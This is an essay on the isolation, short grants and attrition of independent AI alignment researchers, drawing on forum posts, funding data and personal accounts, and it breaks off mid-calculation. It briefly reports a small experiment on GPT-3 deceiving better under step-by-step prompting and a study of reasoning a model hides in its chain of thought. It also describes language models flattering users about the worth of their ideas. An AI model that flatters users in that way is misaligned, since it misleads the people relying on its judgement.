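# Isolation, burnout and attrition among independent AI alignment researchers

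## What independent alignment research is and who does it

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems act in accordance with human values. The worry behind it is that a very capable system could pursue goals its makers never intended, and that people might then be unable to correct it. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, the modern field grew out of the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about 25 years ago. Some alignment work is conceptual, meaning that it develops theory and definitions, for instance of what it means for a machine to have a goal. The rest is empirical, meaning experiments on AI models.

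An independent alignment researcher does alignment research without an employer or a university post, and lives on grants, savings or side work. Most people who do alignment research for a living have an employer. The *AI safety technical research career review* lists the usual employers as major AI labs, universities and independent nonprofits. Staff at a nonprofit that is independent of the AI companies can still be ordinary employees, not independent researchers in this sense. Some independent researchers describe the work as an excellent job, others describe it as lonely and insecure, and some have stopped.

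People can do alignment research independently partly because of how the field developed. Until quite recently, most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe", David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer. The people who cared about it set up their own training programmes and raised money from donors, many with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources. They published online, mainly on LessWrong, a discussion forum of the rationalist community, and on its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. As a result, a researcher without an institutional post can find both funding and readers, which would be much harder in a field such as particle physics.

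### Wentworth's guide of 2021

On 19 November 2021 John Wentworth posted *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* on LessWrong (Wentworth, 2021). He was an independent researcher working on alignment and the theory of agency, roughly the study of what it takes for a system to have goals and act on them. He called this "an awesome job" and wrote that he was 29, would make about $90,000 that year and set his own research agenda. A grant application took him about a day, and he typically got a decision in about a month.

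GreaterWrong (2021), an alternative front end to LessWrong, lists the guide at the top of that month's posts, with 356 points. Three months later, Wagner (2022), in *[Linkpost] How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum and put the salary and the freedom first in his summary.

Wentworth uses "independent" to mean self-employed, with nobody else deciding what the researcher works on or whether the work is useful. In a stronger sense, he also means that the researcher has no ready-made agenda to follow and has to write one. An agenda here is a connected programme of questions and methods that outlasts any single project, meaning one bounded piece of work such as an experiment or a series of posts. He was not describing people who are self-employed on paper but work under a mentor or for an alignment organisation, though some of them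 live on the same grants.

Wentworth thought alignment suited independent researchers because it was "preparadigmatic", a term that goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. In a mature science, researchers broadly agree on what the problems are and which methods count. Kuhn described optics before Newton as a field without such agreement, in which every writer had to start again from the foundations. If alignment is in that state, somebody with an unusual background and no loyalty to an existing approach may contribute more than another researcher following one. But Wentworth warned that independent researchers must keep explaining why they chose their problems and tools, partly for the good of the field and partly because nobody will pay them otherwise.

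Wentworth wrote that funding came mainly from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a grantmaker that has paid many individual alignment researchers. According to a rough model he passed on from one of the fund's managers, a successful applicant usually needed one of three things: an application that showed an understanding of the alignment problem and a real strategy, which was rare; a reference from someone the managers trusted; or public writing that showed the same understanding. He expected most newcomers to need the public writing. He also urged them to start from two questions he took from the mathematician Richard Hamming: what are the most important problems in the field, and how are you going to solve them? He guessed that a large majority of people with clear answers got funded.

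The one-day application came only after the much longer work of reading existing research, settling on a strategy and posting it for criticism. Wentworth quit his job as a data scientist in late 2018, tried several things, and received his first grant in late 2019. He guessed that someone with his background who knew the goal from the start could do it in a few months. Either way, the applicant needs runway, meaning enough money to live on during that time.

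Wentworth wrote the guide in late 2021, when he said that the community now had money and that its main grantmaker complained of having too few good projects to spend it on. His income and one-month wait can't be assumed to hold for later years. He was also writing as someone who had already won several grants.

In a reply to the guide, Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training, described a slower way into the field. He took up alignment in 2019 as a hobby alongside a full-time job and a family, and at first hoped only to write helpful comments on other people's posts. His first original ideas, he wrote, were bad. He blogged about better ones for about a year and then applied to the LTFF, which rejected him. His application then circulated among other funders, and one offered him a grant a few months later. He kept his job until then, so he never had a gap in employment.

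Other replies dealt with risk. One reader worried about people who long for the life they imagine independent researchers have but lack enough savings or family support to sustain it. A researcher in France pointed out that self-employment there makes it harder to rent a flat or get a loan, which was partly why he ran his grants through a nonprofit. A third had just given notice at his job, had enough money to last about three years, and asked how to find out quickly whether he was suited to the research. Wentworth called this a tough question because people in the field disagree about which research is good, and therefore about who is suited to it.

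These replies show that the guide reached people who were weighing the decision, but not how many acted on it. One later reviewer praised the guide but wished for a review by somebody who had used it to get started.

### Whom independent work suits

A year after Wentworth, Marius Hobbhahn gave more guarded advice in *Some advice on independent research* (2022). He was then a doctoral student who had done independent research alongside his PhD for about a year and was about to spend six months on AI safety full time. (He later became chief executive of Apollo Research, an AI safety nonprofit.) Hobbhahn began with an apparent paradox, which implies that almost nobody should be independent. Independent researchers need a good agenda, but existing institutions want to hire anyone who can construct one, and anyone who can't yet do so will probably produce weak work alone.

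Hobbhahn thought independence made sense for people to whom this reasoning doesn't apply. Students whose main research is on another topic already have research skills and can spend some months on alignment without leaving their degree. People between jobs are in a similar position. He considered short periods like these, under a year, the most obvious case. He also included capable people whom organisations would like to employ but have no room for, and people who could get a job but would rather not take it because of where they live or how many hours they want to work.

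The last group is researchers whose agenda no organisation pursues. The paradox fails for them too, but for a different reason. Their agenda may be good even though no institution is interested in hiring for it. Hobbhahn called Wentworth a very good example and said that Neel Nanda, who worked on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models), was on a similar path.

The most is lost when one of these researchers stops, because an agenda with no institutional home can depend on one person, who knows the questions, the reasons for asking them and what has already failed. When a doctoral student drops a side project, the degree and the supervisor's group continue, and when somebody between posts takes a job, a team may well already be working on the same problem. Public posts preserve part of what an independent researcher knows, but if Wentworth was right about how much explaining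 a preparadigmatic field demands, a newcomer will struggle to rebuild the rest from them.

Hobbhahn argued that researchers with their own agendas should become mentors sooner or later, because an agenda new and good enough to win funding is probably worth more than one person's time. Wentworth had by then supervised many scholars at MATS, a training programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors. Such students could in principle continue an agenda without its founder, though Hobbhahn did not present mentoring as a safeguard against departures.

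An agenda may also lack an institutional home because other researchers have examined it and think it is wrong, in which case the field would lose little if it ended. A grant doesn't settle whether those researchers are right. In the discussion under his guide, Wentworth recalled a conversation with Evan Hubinger, who evaluated grant applications. They expected to rank applications very differently but mostly agree on which deserved funding, because there was enough money to back any project with a plausible account of how it could help. Evaluators who reason this way will fund agendas they expect to fail.

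Hobbhahn also distinguished independent research from upskilling, which complicates treating "independent researchers" as one group. Many people who came to him for advice on independent research realized while talking to him that they mostly wanted to understand and replicate existing work, which he called upskilling. The same kinds of grants can fund both, and both can lead to the same kinds of forum posts, but someone who stops upskilling isn't abandoning a research agenda.

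### Choice and fallback

Some researchers work independently because of where they live. In a comment on Hobbhahn's post, Byrnes wrote that he had been independent because he did not want to move to another city, and few if any organisations that might have hired him took remote staff. His profile now lists him as a research fellow at Astera, and he still lives in Boston. Hobbhahn mentioned people who want a lot of time with family and friends, or whose other commitments rule out a full-time job. Wentworth wanted freedom, particularly from the parts of academic life he considered a waste of time.

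A few independent researchers work without grants. Holtman, a computing scientist and systems architect, describes his safety research as self-funded. Others become independent after working elsewhere in the field. Gillen, for example, worked on a team at MIRI and then did independent research on ontology identification, which is roughly the problem of finding where an AI system's model of the world represents the things humans care about.

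Others work independently because they cannot find a job. The *AI safety technical research career review* warns that posts can be very hard to get, and competition for training places is also strong. An unsigned analysis of MATS admissions puts the number of applicants for the summer 2026 cohort at about 2,200, for roughly 120 places. Nobody has reported how many of the rest carry on alone. Those who get in may not find a job either. In December 2024, MATS found that in one group that had gone through the programme's funded extension, 33% were pursuing independent research and a further 17% had not yet found employment. Hobbhahn had worried in 2022 that independent research would become the "one-size-fits-all solution" whenever established institutions ran out of room.

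The two kinds of independent researcher look much alike from outside, since they apply to the same funders and post on the same forums. But they would probably respond differently to a job offer. Someone who became independent because they couldn't find a job has every reason to accept, while someone who did so to pursue a research agenda has to ask whether they could continue it there.

### The missing census

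No published count of the field appears to separate independent researchers from employees, fellows on training programmes and people looking for work. Existing counts are compiled organisation by organisation. One for 2022 put the number of full-time technical researchers at about 300, with independents, academics and trainees grouped in an "other" category of about 80 people. An update for 2025 put the field at roughly 600 technical and 500 non-technical workers. It was also based on a list of organisations, so it leaves out researchers without one, apart from a couple of individuals who have their own entries.

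The closest thing to an estimate of what share of alignment researchers work independently comes from a single programme, MATS. In early to mid 2024 it surveyed the alumni of its first four cohorts, and 72 people replied (46% of those eligible). Of these, 29% (about 21 people) said they were conducting alignment research independently, and 49% said they were working or interning on alignment. The 29% figure cannot be generalised to the field, because it covers only people who had won a place on a selective programme and chose to answer. The category also does not distinguish between sources of funding, so it could include both a researcher on a year's grant and one living on savings between interviews. The unsigned analysis of a later MATS alumni survey, from the third quarter of 2025 with 123 respondents, is less useful because it sorts people by type of employer and has no separate category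 for those without one.

Without a figure for how many people work independently in a given year, no one can calculate what share of them stop.

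## Working alone without feedback

Employed researchers get a lot of help from colleagues without asking for it. A supervisor proposes a problem, a colleague spots a mistake in the first week, when it is still easy to fix, and someone senior eventually says that a project is no longer worth continuing. Meetings create deadlines, and colleagues occasionally praise good work. Independent researchers have to replace all this or work without it, and a few have written in detail about what working without it is like.

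### Choosing a problem and judging its worth

Alex Altair started 2022 fresh from a programming retreat and expected to go back to software engineering. Instead, he spent almost the whole year moving into full-time alignment research. For his final project in AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course, he asked what optimization is, or roughly, what it means for a process to steer the world towards some outcomes and away from others. The question matters for alignment because the systems people worry about would steer very well.

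Altair spent four weeks on the question as part of a course and made a lot of progress. He kept working on it after the course's end date, with no new deadline. He alternated between writing up his results and doing more research, the material kept growing, and in December he thought finishing could easily take several more months.

He spent much of that month wondering whether this made sense, whether he was being grossly inefficient, and whether he should publish a shorter version and move on. For evidence, he tried applying what he had learned about optimization to other alignment problems, since it had cleared up his own confusion and might help elsewhere. The attempt was inconclusive. He counted that against the project but still couldn't decide how much more effort the write-up deserved.

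Other people's reactions didn't settle the question for Altair either. He had explained the details several times, and nobody had reacted as if the ideas were fundamentally wrong, but nobody had said they could use them in their own research. Most said "huh, neat", and some had a question or a criticism. People might respond that way to a sound but unimportant idea, or to an important one they hadn't had time to think through. A colleague on the same project would have had to work out whether Altair was right, because their own next step would have depended on it.

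Altair had no research partners, mentors or students, and nobody he regularly talked to about his research. He called this an ongoing failure and attributed it to not being extroverted enough to bother. He thought he was missing quick sanity checks, new ideas and news of opportunities. He was left to judge his work by things he could count, such as posts written, theorems proved and compliments received. He had few of these, and he took that as weak evidence that he wasn't doing a good job. But people in the field also kept telling him that research is hard and that nobody should expect results. If a lack of results is normal, a researcher can learn very little from it about whether to carry on.

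The same uncertainty affected how he spent each day. He almost never woke up with a clear reason to pick one task over another. He no longer knew how good he was at mathematics, and he didn't know whether to spend half a year on textbooks, how much machine learning he needed, or how much effort to put into prioritizing.

The replies to Altair's account of his year were warmer than "huh, neat". One reader loved his posts on optimization and thought it would be hugely valuable to be able to answer any question on the topic. Another was eagerly waiting for the rest and had meanwhile started a synthesis of the existing material, which they expected to publish within a couple of weeks and to be worse than Altair's. This reader pointed out that Altair could save other people time by sharing what he already had.

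Duplicated effort can waste more than that. *So you want to contribute to AI governance research* describes an independent project on AI governance and biological risk that turned out to overlap with unpublished work. The author had consulted experts beforehand, but they could speak only about their own work, and none knew the whole field well enough to warn of the overlap. Somebody employed where the unpublished work was going on would probably have heard about it from colleagues. The author's later project in global health went better because a partner organisation had clear views on how to make the work useful.

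Experience in the field doesn't necessarily make it easier to choose what to research. *Retrospective 12 [sic] months since MIRI* was written by someone who had worked full time on a contract at MIRI. When the project ended, they no longer knew what research would make AI safe, or what would resolve that confusion.

### Deadlines, attention and days off

Bart Bussmann tried independent research for two months in 2023, on a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), to find out whether it suited him. He moved between subfields of alignment, picked an open problem in each, worked on it for a week or two and tracked how hopeful he felt and how much progress he made. He loved it, and wrote that millions of intellectuals hope for this kind of freedom once they get tenure or retire.

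He also found it hard, largely because he had to make decisions that an employer would have made or at least shared. He had to decide when to change direction, whether to finish an old project before starting a new one, and how to divide his time between learning, thinking, experimenting and writing. Coding and running experiments took less time than he had expected. Deciding on the next step and writing up the results took much longer, and he concluded that he should have spent more time with pen and paper.

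Bussmann had nobody to tell him when he had done enough for the day. He wrote that independent researchers have to decide for themselves whether a day off or a holiday is acceptable, and may feel guilty about taking it or feel that they are wasting donors' money. An employee can go home after finishing what the manager asked for, but someone with a grant to help prevent a catastrophe has to set their own stopping point.

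Bussmann worked at home for the first month and in the local effective altruism office for the second. He wrote that having a desk there made a lot of difference. His coworkers got him to take breaks, which he found much more restful with someone to talk to. He could complain when he was stuck, celebrate when something worked, and get quick reactions to what he was doing. He didn't collaborate with anyone on a project during the trial, so these benefits came only from having company. The comparison covers just two months of one person's life, and by the second he also had a month's practice. He wanted to continue after the trial, but the grant he applied for fell through.

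Altair paid people for similar company while he worked. He has written that a lifelong attention problem had always limited what he could do, and that in mid-2022 he found the best remedy so far in "body-doubling", a technique in which someone with ADHD works with another person sitting beside them. He looked for sociable graduate students who had their own computer work and paid them the minimum wage to do it next to him. For about a fifth of the time, he also explained his problems aloud to them. Programmers call this rubber-duck debugging, because explaining a problem aloud, even to a rubber duck, often exposes the flaw.

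Altair found that each extra hour he scheduled gave him another hour of research, and the limit became how many hours he could fill with willing people. The students often told him that they got more done too. They could keep him at his desk, but they supplied almost nothing of what he said he lacked from research colleagues, and couldn't tell him whether optimization was worth a year of work.

### Finding out when to stop

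The clearest example of stopping too late comes from a research engineer's 2025 account of several years spent trying to get into AI safety. The engineer had been a senior software developer and in 2022 allowed about six months for the move, aiming for a job at an AI lab that year. It took far longer, partly because of the war in Ukraine and emigration that summer, and partly because the engineer read too much theory for someone better suited to engineering.

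In 2023 the engineer joined a project at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, and spent 453 hours on it over 10 to 12 months, or roughly ten hours a week. The team eventually got a paper into a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but the engineer considers the project a mistake. The camp's final presentation was a natural end, and in hindsight the team should have published what it had then, because the months of work that followed did not improve the results. The engineer had teammates on the project, so company alone doesn't solve this problem.

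By contrast, the engineer spent a few hours on each of two applications to a bounty scheme at the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and both were accepted. The engineer built one of the proposed tests in about three weeks, won the bounty, and valued the outcome more than months on training programmes. The engineer advises choosing projects of one or two months, having senior researchers or the community approve them first, publishing often and spending much less time on theory.

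This is sensible advice for someone who needs to become visible and find out quickly what they are good at. But the engineer describes a field where a few people take nearly all the rewards, so one success is weak evidence for the method behind it. The advice also wouldn't have helped Altair much, because a rule against projects longer than six months would have ended the optimization work in mid-2022, whether or not the work was any good.

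Jay Bailey, a software engineer in Brisbane, spent much of 2023 learning which research he should not do. He began the year at MATS, then called SERI MATS. His goal had been simply to get in, and he applied to a wide range of mentors and ended up on work that didn't greatly excite him. Surrounded by people who wanted to solve the whole alignment problem, he spent a lot of time improving his mathematics, though he was never going to catch up with people who had pure mathematics degrees and had competed in international olympiads.

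While waiting for a project there, Bailey and another participant tested whether GPT-3 became better at deception when they prompted it to reason step by step. It did, and they wrote up the result within a day or two. Their mentor asked them not to publish it, for fear that it would help people build more capable systems. Bailey disagreed about the danger but accepted the decision. Afterwards he showed less initiative, and he blamed himself for not being more resilient. His experience shows that a mentor's feedback can also discourage a researcher.

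Back home, Bailey taught himself interpretability, and for a while it went well. Then he entered a two-week research sprint with a partner who was quicker, had brought the idea and, because of their time zones, was always a day ahead. After a week the partner proposed that they continue separately, and a few days later Bailey gave up. He had already accepted six months' funding to do more of this kind of research when he decided that he was a poor fit for it, which studying alone had not shown him.

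Bailey made that grant useful by changing his role. His collaborator, Joseph Bloom, had planned to work from Melbourne but moved to Britain, and at first the two struggled to work together. They eventually agreed that Bloom would do the research while Bailey did the engineering tasks Bloom kept putting off. Bailey justified this split by comparative advantage. If Bloom could do five times as much research as Bailey but only twice as much engineering, both gained when Bailey did the engineering, even though Bloom was better at both. Near the end of the year, Bailey took a job with the UK government's AI task force.

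### Conceptual and empirical work

Altair could not tell whether a year's work had been worth doing, while the engineer had results but worried that someone else would get there first. Much of the difference comes from the type of research each did.

Conceptual work has few external tests. Researchers can't test a definition of optimization by running it, and when a field hasn't agreed on its problems, they can't simply check whether the definition solves one of them. Altair wrote that he didn't know, even in principle, how to get feedback on how he divided his time. Proofs help because researchers can check them for errors, but a correct theorem may still address the wrong problem.

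An experiment on an AI model gives a result even if nobody is around to comment. One independent researcher, who had quit a job and studied for six months before starting empirical work, advised others to choose projects with fast feedback and avoid going for long without knowing whether something works. The researcher added that knowing whether it works is different from knowing whether it is valuable. Empirical researchers who work alone can therefore detect errors more easily than Altair, but they may know little more than Altair about whether their question is important.

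Independent researchers also have competitors. The engineer warned that a study can become outdated within weeks because a group at Google or OpenAI has run a similar experiment, and recommended small, specialised questions, perhaps taken from the "future work" sections of recent papers. The engineer chose to study reasoning that a model hides in its written chain of thought. Independent researchers learn about a company's experiments when they are published, whereas an employee may already know what a neighbouring team is about to publish.

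The researcher who recommended fast feedback also predicted that people who find it hard to work without it will drift towards empirical topics, especially interpretability, where tools already exist and small experiments are possible. If so, isolation affects what the field studies as well as how its members feel. Hobbhahn argued for independence partly because it allows people to pursue agendas that no institution pursues, but few people are equipped to criticise such agendas.

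Some would welcome a drift towards measurable work. One critic of independent research argued that publishing at a good conference and earning substantial citations show researchers that they are making progress, and that alignment should aim to become an ordinary academic field. The critic suggested finding a supervisor who doesn't work on safety but is happy for a student to do so, because research takes longer alone and supervision helps researchers develop intuition faster.

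The opposing view is that people who can stay confused for years do best at the hardest work in a young field. In a LessWrong discussion about who should work on alignment, one participant pointed out that Darwin and Einstein went for years without publishable results on their main questions. Einstein took about ten years to get from his first inkling of relativity to the special theory and nearly gave up several times, and a researcher who insisted on regular signs of progress would have stopped.

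Another participant replied that these examples suffer from survivorship bias, since plenty of equally obsessed people may have spent their lives on the wrong thing. This participant thought people without the temperament for such work could still gamble on it but should expect that it probably won't work out. Einstein is also a poor model of isolation. He went a long time without results, but a third contributor noted that he sent more than 14,500 letters in his lifetime and received more than 16,200, though it is unclear how many were technical. The contributor added that Einstein's friend Marcel Grossmann helped with the mathematics of general relativity.

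### Researchers who do well alone

Altair thought he was an especially good fit for independent research, leaving aside how good he was at it. He wrote that he spends all day restraining himself from investigating everything around him, and that he finds the idea of being handed a research problem bizarre because he has far more ideas than time. He called himself socially resilient. He felt no need for his work to impress others and didn't much care about status, so if the optimization project came to nothing, his main regret would be the time lost.

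This helps to explain how he could carry on for a year with so little response, but it doesn't replace the response. A person who isn't bothered by silence is under less pressure to find out what it means, and Altair saw this himself. He felt "meh" about going out of his way to work with people and wondered whether that was a huge mistake. But he wasn't completely isolated. He listed several things that drew him further into alignment in 2022, including a community that supported him with money and ideas, and conversations at conferences in which he could hold his own.

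The researcher who advised fast feedback took some pride in not relying heavily on a mentor. Working alone had taught them a lot and opened up opportunities, even if the work later proved to be of little value. But the researcher also found it weird that people in alignment expect to be productive on their own, and suspected that most are more productive in groups.

Many people in alignment share that suspicion. One dissenter argued that much of the best work comes from independent researchers or very small organisations. The dissenter conceded that many independents never make much progress and that organisations get more reliable output from the people they hire, but thought a large part of that output does harm, because people who lose their way on a hard problem at a company end up making AI models more capable. An independent researcher who loses their way may produce nothing, which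 the dissenter considered better. This argument rests on personal judgements of which work is good, and it groups solitary researchers with teams of three or four, who have colleagues.

### Finding other people

The simplest remedy is to work in the same room as other people, as Bussmann did for a month in an office. A reader of Altair's account said that working near someone else who is also working helps a great deal, but that it had become harder to arrange after moving away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A researcher in London, who had been independent for a few months after nine months of study, offered to set up co-working with regular feedback and updates. This researcher had narrowly missed out on jobs at local organisations, and found it hard to know whether to stick with an idea when each round of work took so long.

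Collaboration supplies more feedback and accountability, even when the collaborators don't commit equal time. Bussmann expected it to help in future because people who have made a commitment to someone else don't want to look stupid or lazy. In *I should consider asymmetric part-time collaborators*, Matuschak, an independent researcher outside alignment, writes that he struggled to find partners because he had assumed they must be available full time. He suggests that someone with a job who meets him one or two evenings a week could serve as a well-informed sounding board and create some obligation to make progress. He and Michael Nielsen began one of their projects in roughly this way.

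In *Gretta Duleba’s Shortform*, Duleba (2026) describes moving to full-time technical alignment research in January 2026. She works with Wentworth on his agenda of natural abstractions, roughly the idea that different minds will tend to form the same high-level concepts. Her full-time job is to understand his work, which he explains to her as a side task. A few hours of his explanations give her about a week of material. If that ratio holds for others, a mentor can support someone with a few hours of explanation a week. Wentworth may benefit too, because Duleba has found that he has many ideas he has never properly written down, and she plans to write them up.

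Help with a specific project can also make a big difference. Karpov, a research engineer in AI safety, credits Apart Research, a nonprofit that runs short research events and supports the people who do well in them, with invaluable help on work that three workshops accepted. He wrote this to support Apart's appeal for funds, and we can't know what he would have achieved without Apart's help. Working with a partner can help people who are still learning. In *Deco’s quick takes*, Deco describes programming in pairs on a course, often as the weaker partner, and judges that having somebody explain an unfamiliar concept taught twice as much as struggling alone.

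A researcher who can't find a partner can publish unfinished work. *Independent research*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes an argument that independent work gets less attention than equally good work from organisations because independent researchers have no network to share it. Posting more often would let people see what the researcher is doing and perhaps offer feedback. *Research without permission*, written by a newcomer working from home, is an example of this approach. The author tests ideas in public, tells others who are unsure whether their ideas "count" that they are not alone, and invites people working on related questions to talk.

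Public feedback has drawbacks. Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, felt insecure about his credentials when he started in alignment and trusted other people's reactions more than his own taste. He began to worry about upvotes and harsh criticism in the comments, and later concluded that he had focused on seeming smart and defensible. Votes are tempting to someone who gets little other feedback because they arrive quickly and in numbers, but readers can upvote a post that nobody has checked.

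### Language models as colleagues

When GPT-4 was still new, independent researchers were trying out language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as substitutes for colleagues. The researcher who advised fast feedback held imaginary meetings among an engineer, a scientist, a manager and an outsider with no loyalty to the project, and wrote up the minutes. Sometimes GPT-4 played the parts. The exercise was fun and produced ideas.

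By 2026 models could do much more of the work. Willison (2026) quoted a researcher who used to run a rough first test of an idea himself or ask a student to do it. Now he gives the question to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and gets a first answer after a few days of computing, without taking up anyone else's time. He is not an independent alignment researcher, but someone without students or colleagues would seem to benefit even more. A model can also help a person who is stuck. Tan (2026) put off writing an email because it felt impossible. After talking briefly to Claude, he realised he had been assuming, without realising it, that he must resolve a huge open question first, and he then wrote the email easily.

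Asking a model whether an idea is good is much riskier than using it, as these users did, to get an experiment or a fresh look at a task. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, a LessWrong post from July 2025, explains why. After a model has learned to predict text, its developers train it further on ratings of its replies. They can reward correct answers to factual questions, but on vaguer questions they largely reward what people like. The model is also very good at inferring what a particular user hopes to hear from a few clues. Someone who writes like a serious researcher close to a breakthrough is therefore encouraged as if they were one, whatever the idea is worth. According to the post, asking for brutal honesty doesn't fix this, because a model that attacks every idea doesn't help the user tell good ideas from bad ones either.

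Conceptual alignment research is particularly vulnerable because it has so few other ways to test ideas. According to the post, one typical result of these conversations is the discovery of a new framework for alignment, often involving evolution or recursion. The post recommends using models to learn facts, but advises people to write up original ideas without a model's help and show them to other humans.

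Two months later, *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025) proposed a way to get a more reliable answer. The researcher opens a model that has no memory of earlier conversations, decides in advance how much weight to give its verdict, and submits the work without saying whose it is, because models tend to praise a user's own work. If the verdict is bad, the researcher shouldn't take it back to the first model, which will probably explain it away. Work that passes still needs a falsifiable prediction, an experiment to test it, and human readers.

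In the discussion under *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, Charlie Steiner objected that plenty of good science starts without a hypothesis or an experiment. He thought it was better to ask whether someone knows the state of the field and has done the hard work of making an idea useful to other scientists. That standard is hard to meet for someone who has no contact with those scientists. Another commenter suggested having models simulate named experts to collect the obvious objections. The same commenter recommended asking models to search for earlier work rather than asking whether an idea is new, because they answer "yes" to that question too readily.

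Both posts describe models from 2025, and newer ones may be better at evaluating ideas. Separately, the many weak papers written with models affect even independent researchers who never use them. Readers who have been through dozens of such papers stop reading at the first sign of machine-written prose, and experts have more reason than before to ignore messages from strangers.

Someone who replied to eggsyntax's post in 2026 had run into both problems. They had spent a long time on a theory in the style of early cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, and had used an AI model to help organise the reasoning. When they first read the post in 2025, they recognised the warning signs and felt "crushed and humiliated", then half decided that the warning didn't apply and carried on with a constant sense of dread. Few people would engage with the ideas, and the experts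 never wrote back. The person eventually decided to write the work up for peer review, because then somebody would be obliged to read it.

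## Short grants and gaps in income

Many independent alignment researchers live on grants that last between three months and a year. They therefore repeatedly apply for funding, wait for an answer, do the work, and then either win another grant or run out of money.

### One grant cycle

Wentworth's grant application took him about a day, but applying to a training programme can take much longer. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), one applicant reports spending 22 hours applying to MATS: 4 on the general form, 13 on applications to particular mentors, 2 on a coding test and 3 on a trial task. MATS did not offer the applicant a place. The time was unpaid, though the applicant could reuse some of the answers because other programmes ask similar questions.

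The LTFF took a median of 29 days to respond to applications between January 2022 and April 2023, close to the month Wentworth had described. Some applicants waited far longer. One who applied at the end of April 2023 wrote about four months later that they had emailed the fund twice and heard nothing. Someone from the fund apologised for the delay and for missing the emails.

If the fund liked a proposal, one of its managers worked out the amount by estimating what the applicant would earn for similar work in industry where they planned to live, and comparing the request with about 70% of that. Managers were more likely to cut a high request than to raise a low one. The fund's chair and the director of EA Funds, which housed the fund, then reviewed the figure. Payment could come months after approval. The LTFF approved a year's stipend of $220,000 for Alex Turner in April 2023 and had still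 not paid it in July.

The LTFF generally expected grantees to work full time, but anyone who wants to continue must also reapply before the money runs out. On a six-month grant, a researcher who allows one month for a decision has to apply after five months. One who allows four months has to apply after two months, with very little completed work from the first grant.

After the first month of his trial, Bussmann applied to Lightspeed Grants, a new grantmaker planning to give away $5 million in its first round. It turned him down, which left him with no income until he could find another grant. He signed up with a local food delivery service so he could pay the rent by delivering pizzas while he waited for answers. He also planned to enter a machine learning contest, hoping to win prize money.

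Bussmann told other people considering independent research to have a flexible income like this ready. This is good advice, though delivery work takes time away from research. EA Funds acknowledges that applicants who can't get money in time may instead choose something more permanent, such as a PhD or a secure job, even though they expect to do less good that way.

### Costs that a salary hides

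A grant of $70,000 is worth less than a salary of $70,000. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, estimates that an employee typically costs about 30% more than their gross salary because the employer also pays for payroll taxes, health insurance, pensions and the like. Office space, travel and computing bring the total to roughly twice the salary. Independent researchers have to pay whichever of these costs apply to them, though some grants include money for expenses.

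Oliver Habryka, one of the LTFF's managers, thought that self-employed people should get about 20 to 40% more than employees to make up for these costs. But under the fund's 70% rule, somebody who could earn $100,000 in industry would get $70,000, which on Habryka's estimate would leave them about as well off as an employee on $50,000 to $58,000. This is a rough guide, since taxes and health care differ between countries and managers could depart from the rule.

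Gaps between grants reduce the figure further. If the same person goes two months of the year without a grant, the $70,000 becomes about $58,000, equivalent to a salary of roughly $42,000 to $49,000. They also need savings to live on during the gap. The LTFF once gave an anonymous applicant $12,000 for two months of living expenses while they waited to join an American think tank. Someone with similar expenses would need $18,000 of their own to cover a three-month gap.

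People with children or a mortgage will find short grants and gaps in income hard to accept. After starting Apollo Research, Hobbhahn argued that almost nobody with a family or existing work experience was willing to take the risk of independent research. In his experience, women were also less willing than men, though he stressed that this was anecdotal. If he is right, short grants affect who becomes an independent researcher as well as how long they stay.

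### What the LTFF paid

In late 2024, one of the LTFF's managers put the typical stipend at about $100,000 a year. The median LTFF grant for AI safety was $25,000, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which would cover about three months at that rate. The median at Open Philanthropy, the large foundation now called Coefficient Giving, was $257,000.

Actual stipends varied widely. In late 2022 and early 2023, the fund gave Joseph Bloom, who later worked with Bailey, $50,000 for six months of research, and gave Gillen $40,000, also for six months. Another researcher got $11,000 for six months, and a fourth, who was also starting a local group in Buenos Aires, got $6,000. Part of the variation comes from differences in the cost of living and in how much people asked for. Researchers who asked for little may have made their money go further, but they had less chance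 to save for a gap in income.

It is harder to establish how many applicants succeeded. Longterm Wiki's *Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF)* gives an acceptance rate of 19.3% for 2023, but this figure is second-hand and provisional. It covers all kinds of applications, so it doesn't show an established researcher's chance of getting a second grant. Previous grantees probably did better than newcomers, but renewal was not automatic. The Long-Term Future Fund's fictionalised list of grants it had narrowly accepted or rejected included a six-month stipend to *continue* independent AI safety research.

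### The shortages of 2022 and 2023

For most of 2022, funding was unusually easy to get. By one estimate, the Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave about $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August. FTX went bankrupt on 11 November and the fund closed. According to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, recipients had to return many of the donations made after 11 August. Someone living on a stipend could therefore owe money they had already spent on rent.

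The LTFF was still open, but it had less money and many more applicants. It received an average of 35 applications a month in the second half of 2021, 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. At the end of 2022 it raised its standard for applications. It estimated that the new standard would have excluded 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year.

The situation got worse in 2023. The fund was spending about $1 million a month that spring, and on 3 July it had $992,870 left. It put on hold roughly the lowest-rated 40% of the grants that met its new, higher standard. At least one applicant didn't know about the hold, according to a forum user who had spoken to them.

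Many funders got their money from the same few sources, so applying to several gave researchers less protection than it seemed to. Open Philanthropy provided about 45% of the LTFF's funding in 2022. Jaan Tallinn was the main source of money for both Lightspeed and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large AI safety funder. After the collapse, Habryka was very unsure but wondered whether the field should pay much lower stipends to withstand such shocks, even if it lost talented people. Lower stipends would spread the money over more people but leave each with smaller savings for the next shortage.

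### How the risk adds up

The length of a grant matters as much as the chance of getting one, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a researcher already has a first grant, and each renewal succeeds with probability *r*, independently of the others. The chance of getting through *k* renewals without a break is then *r*ᵏ.

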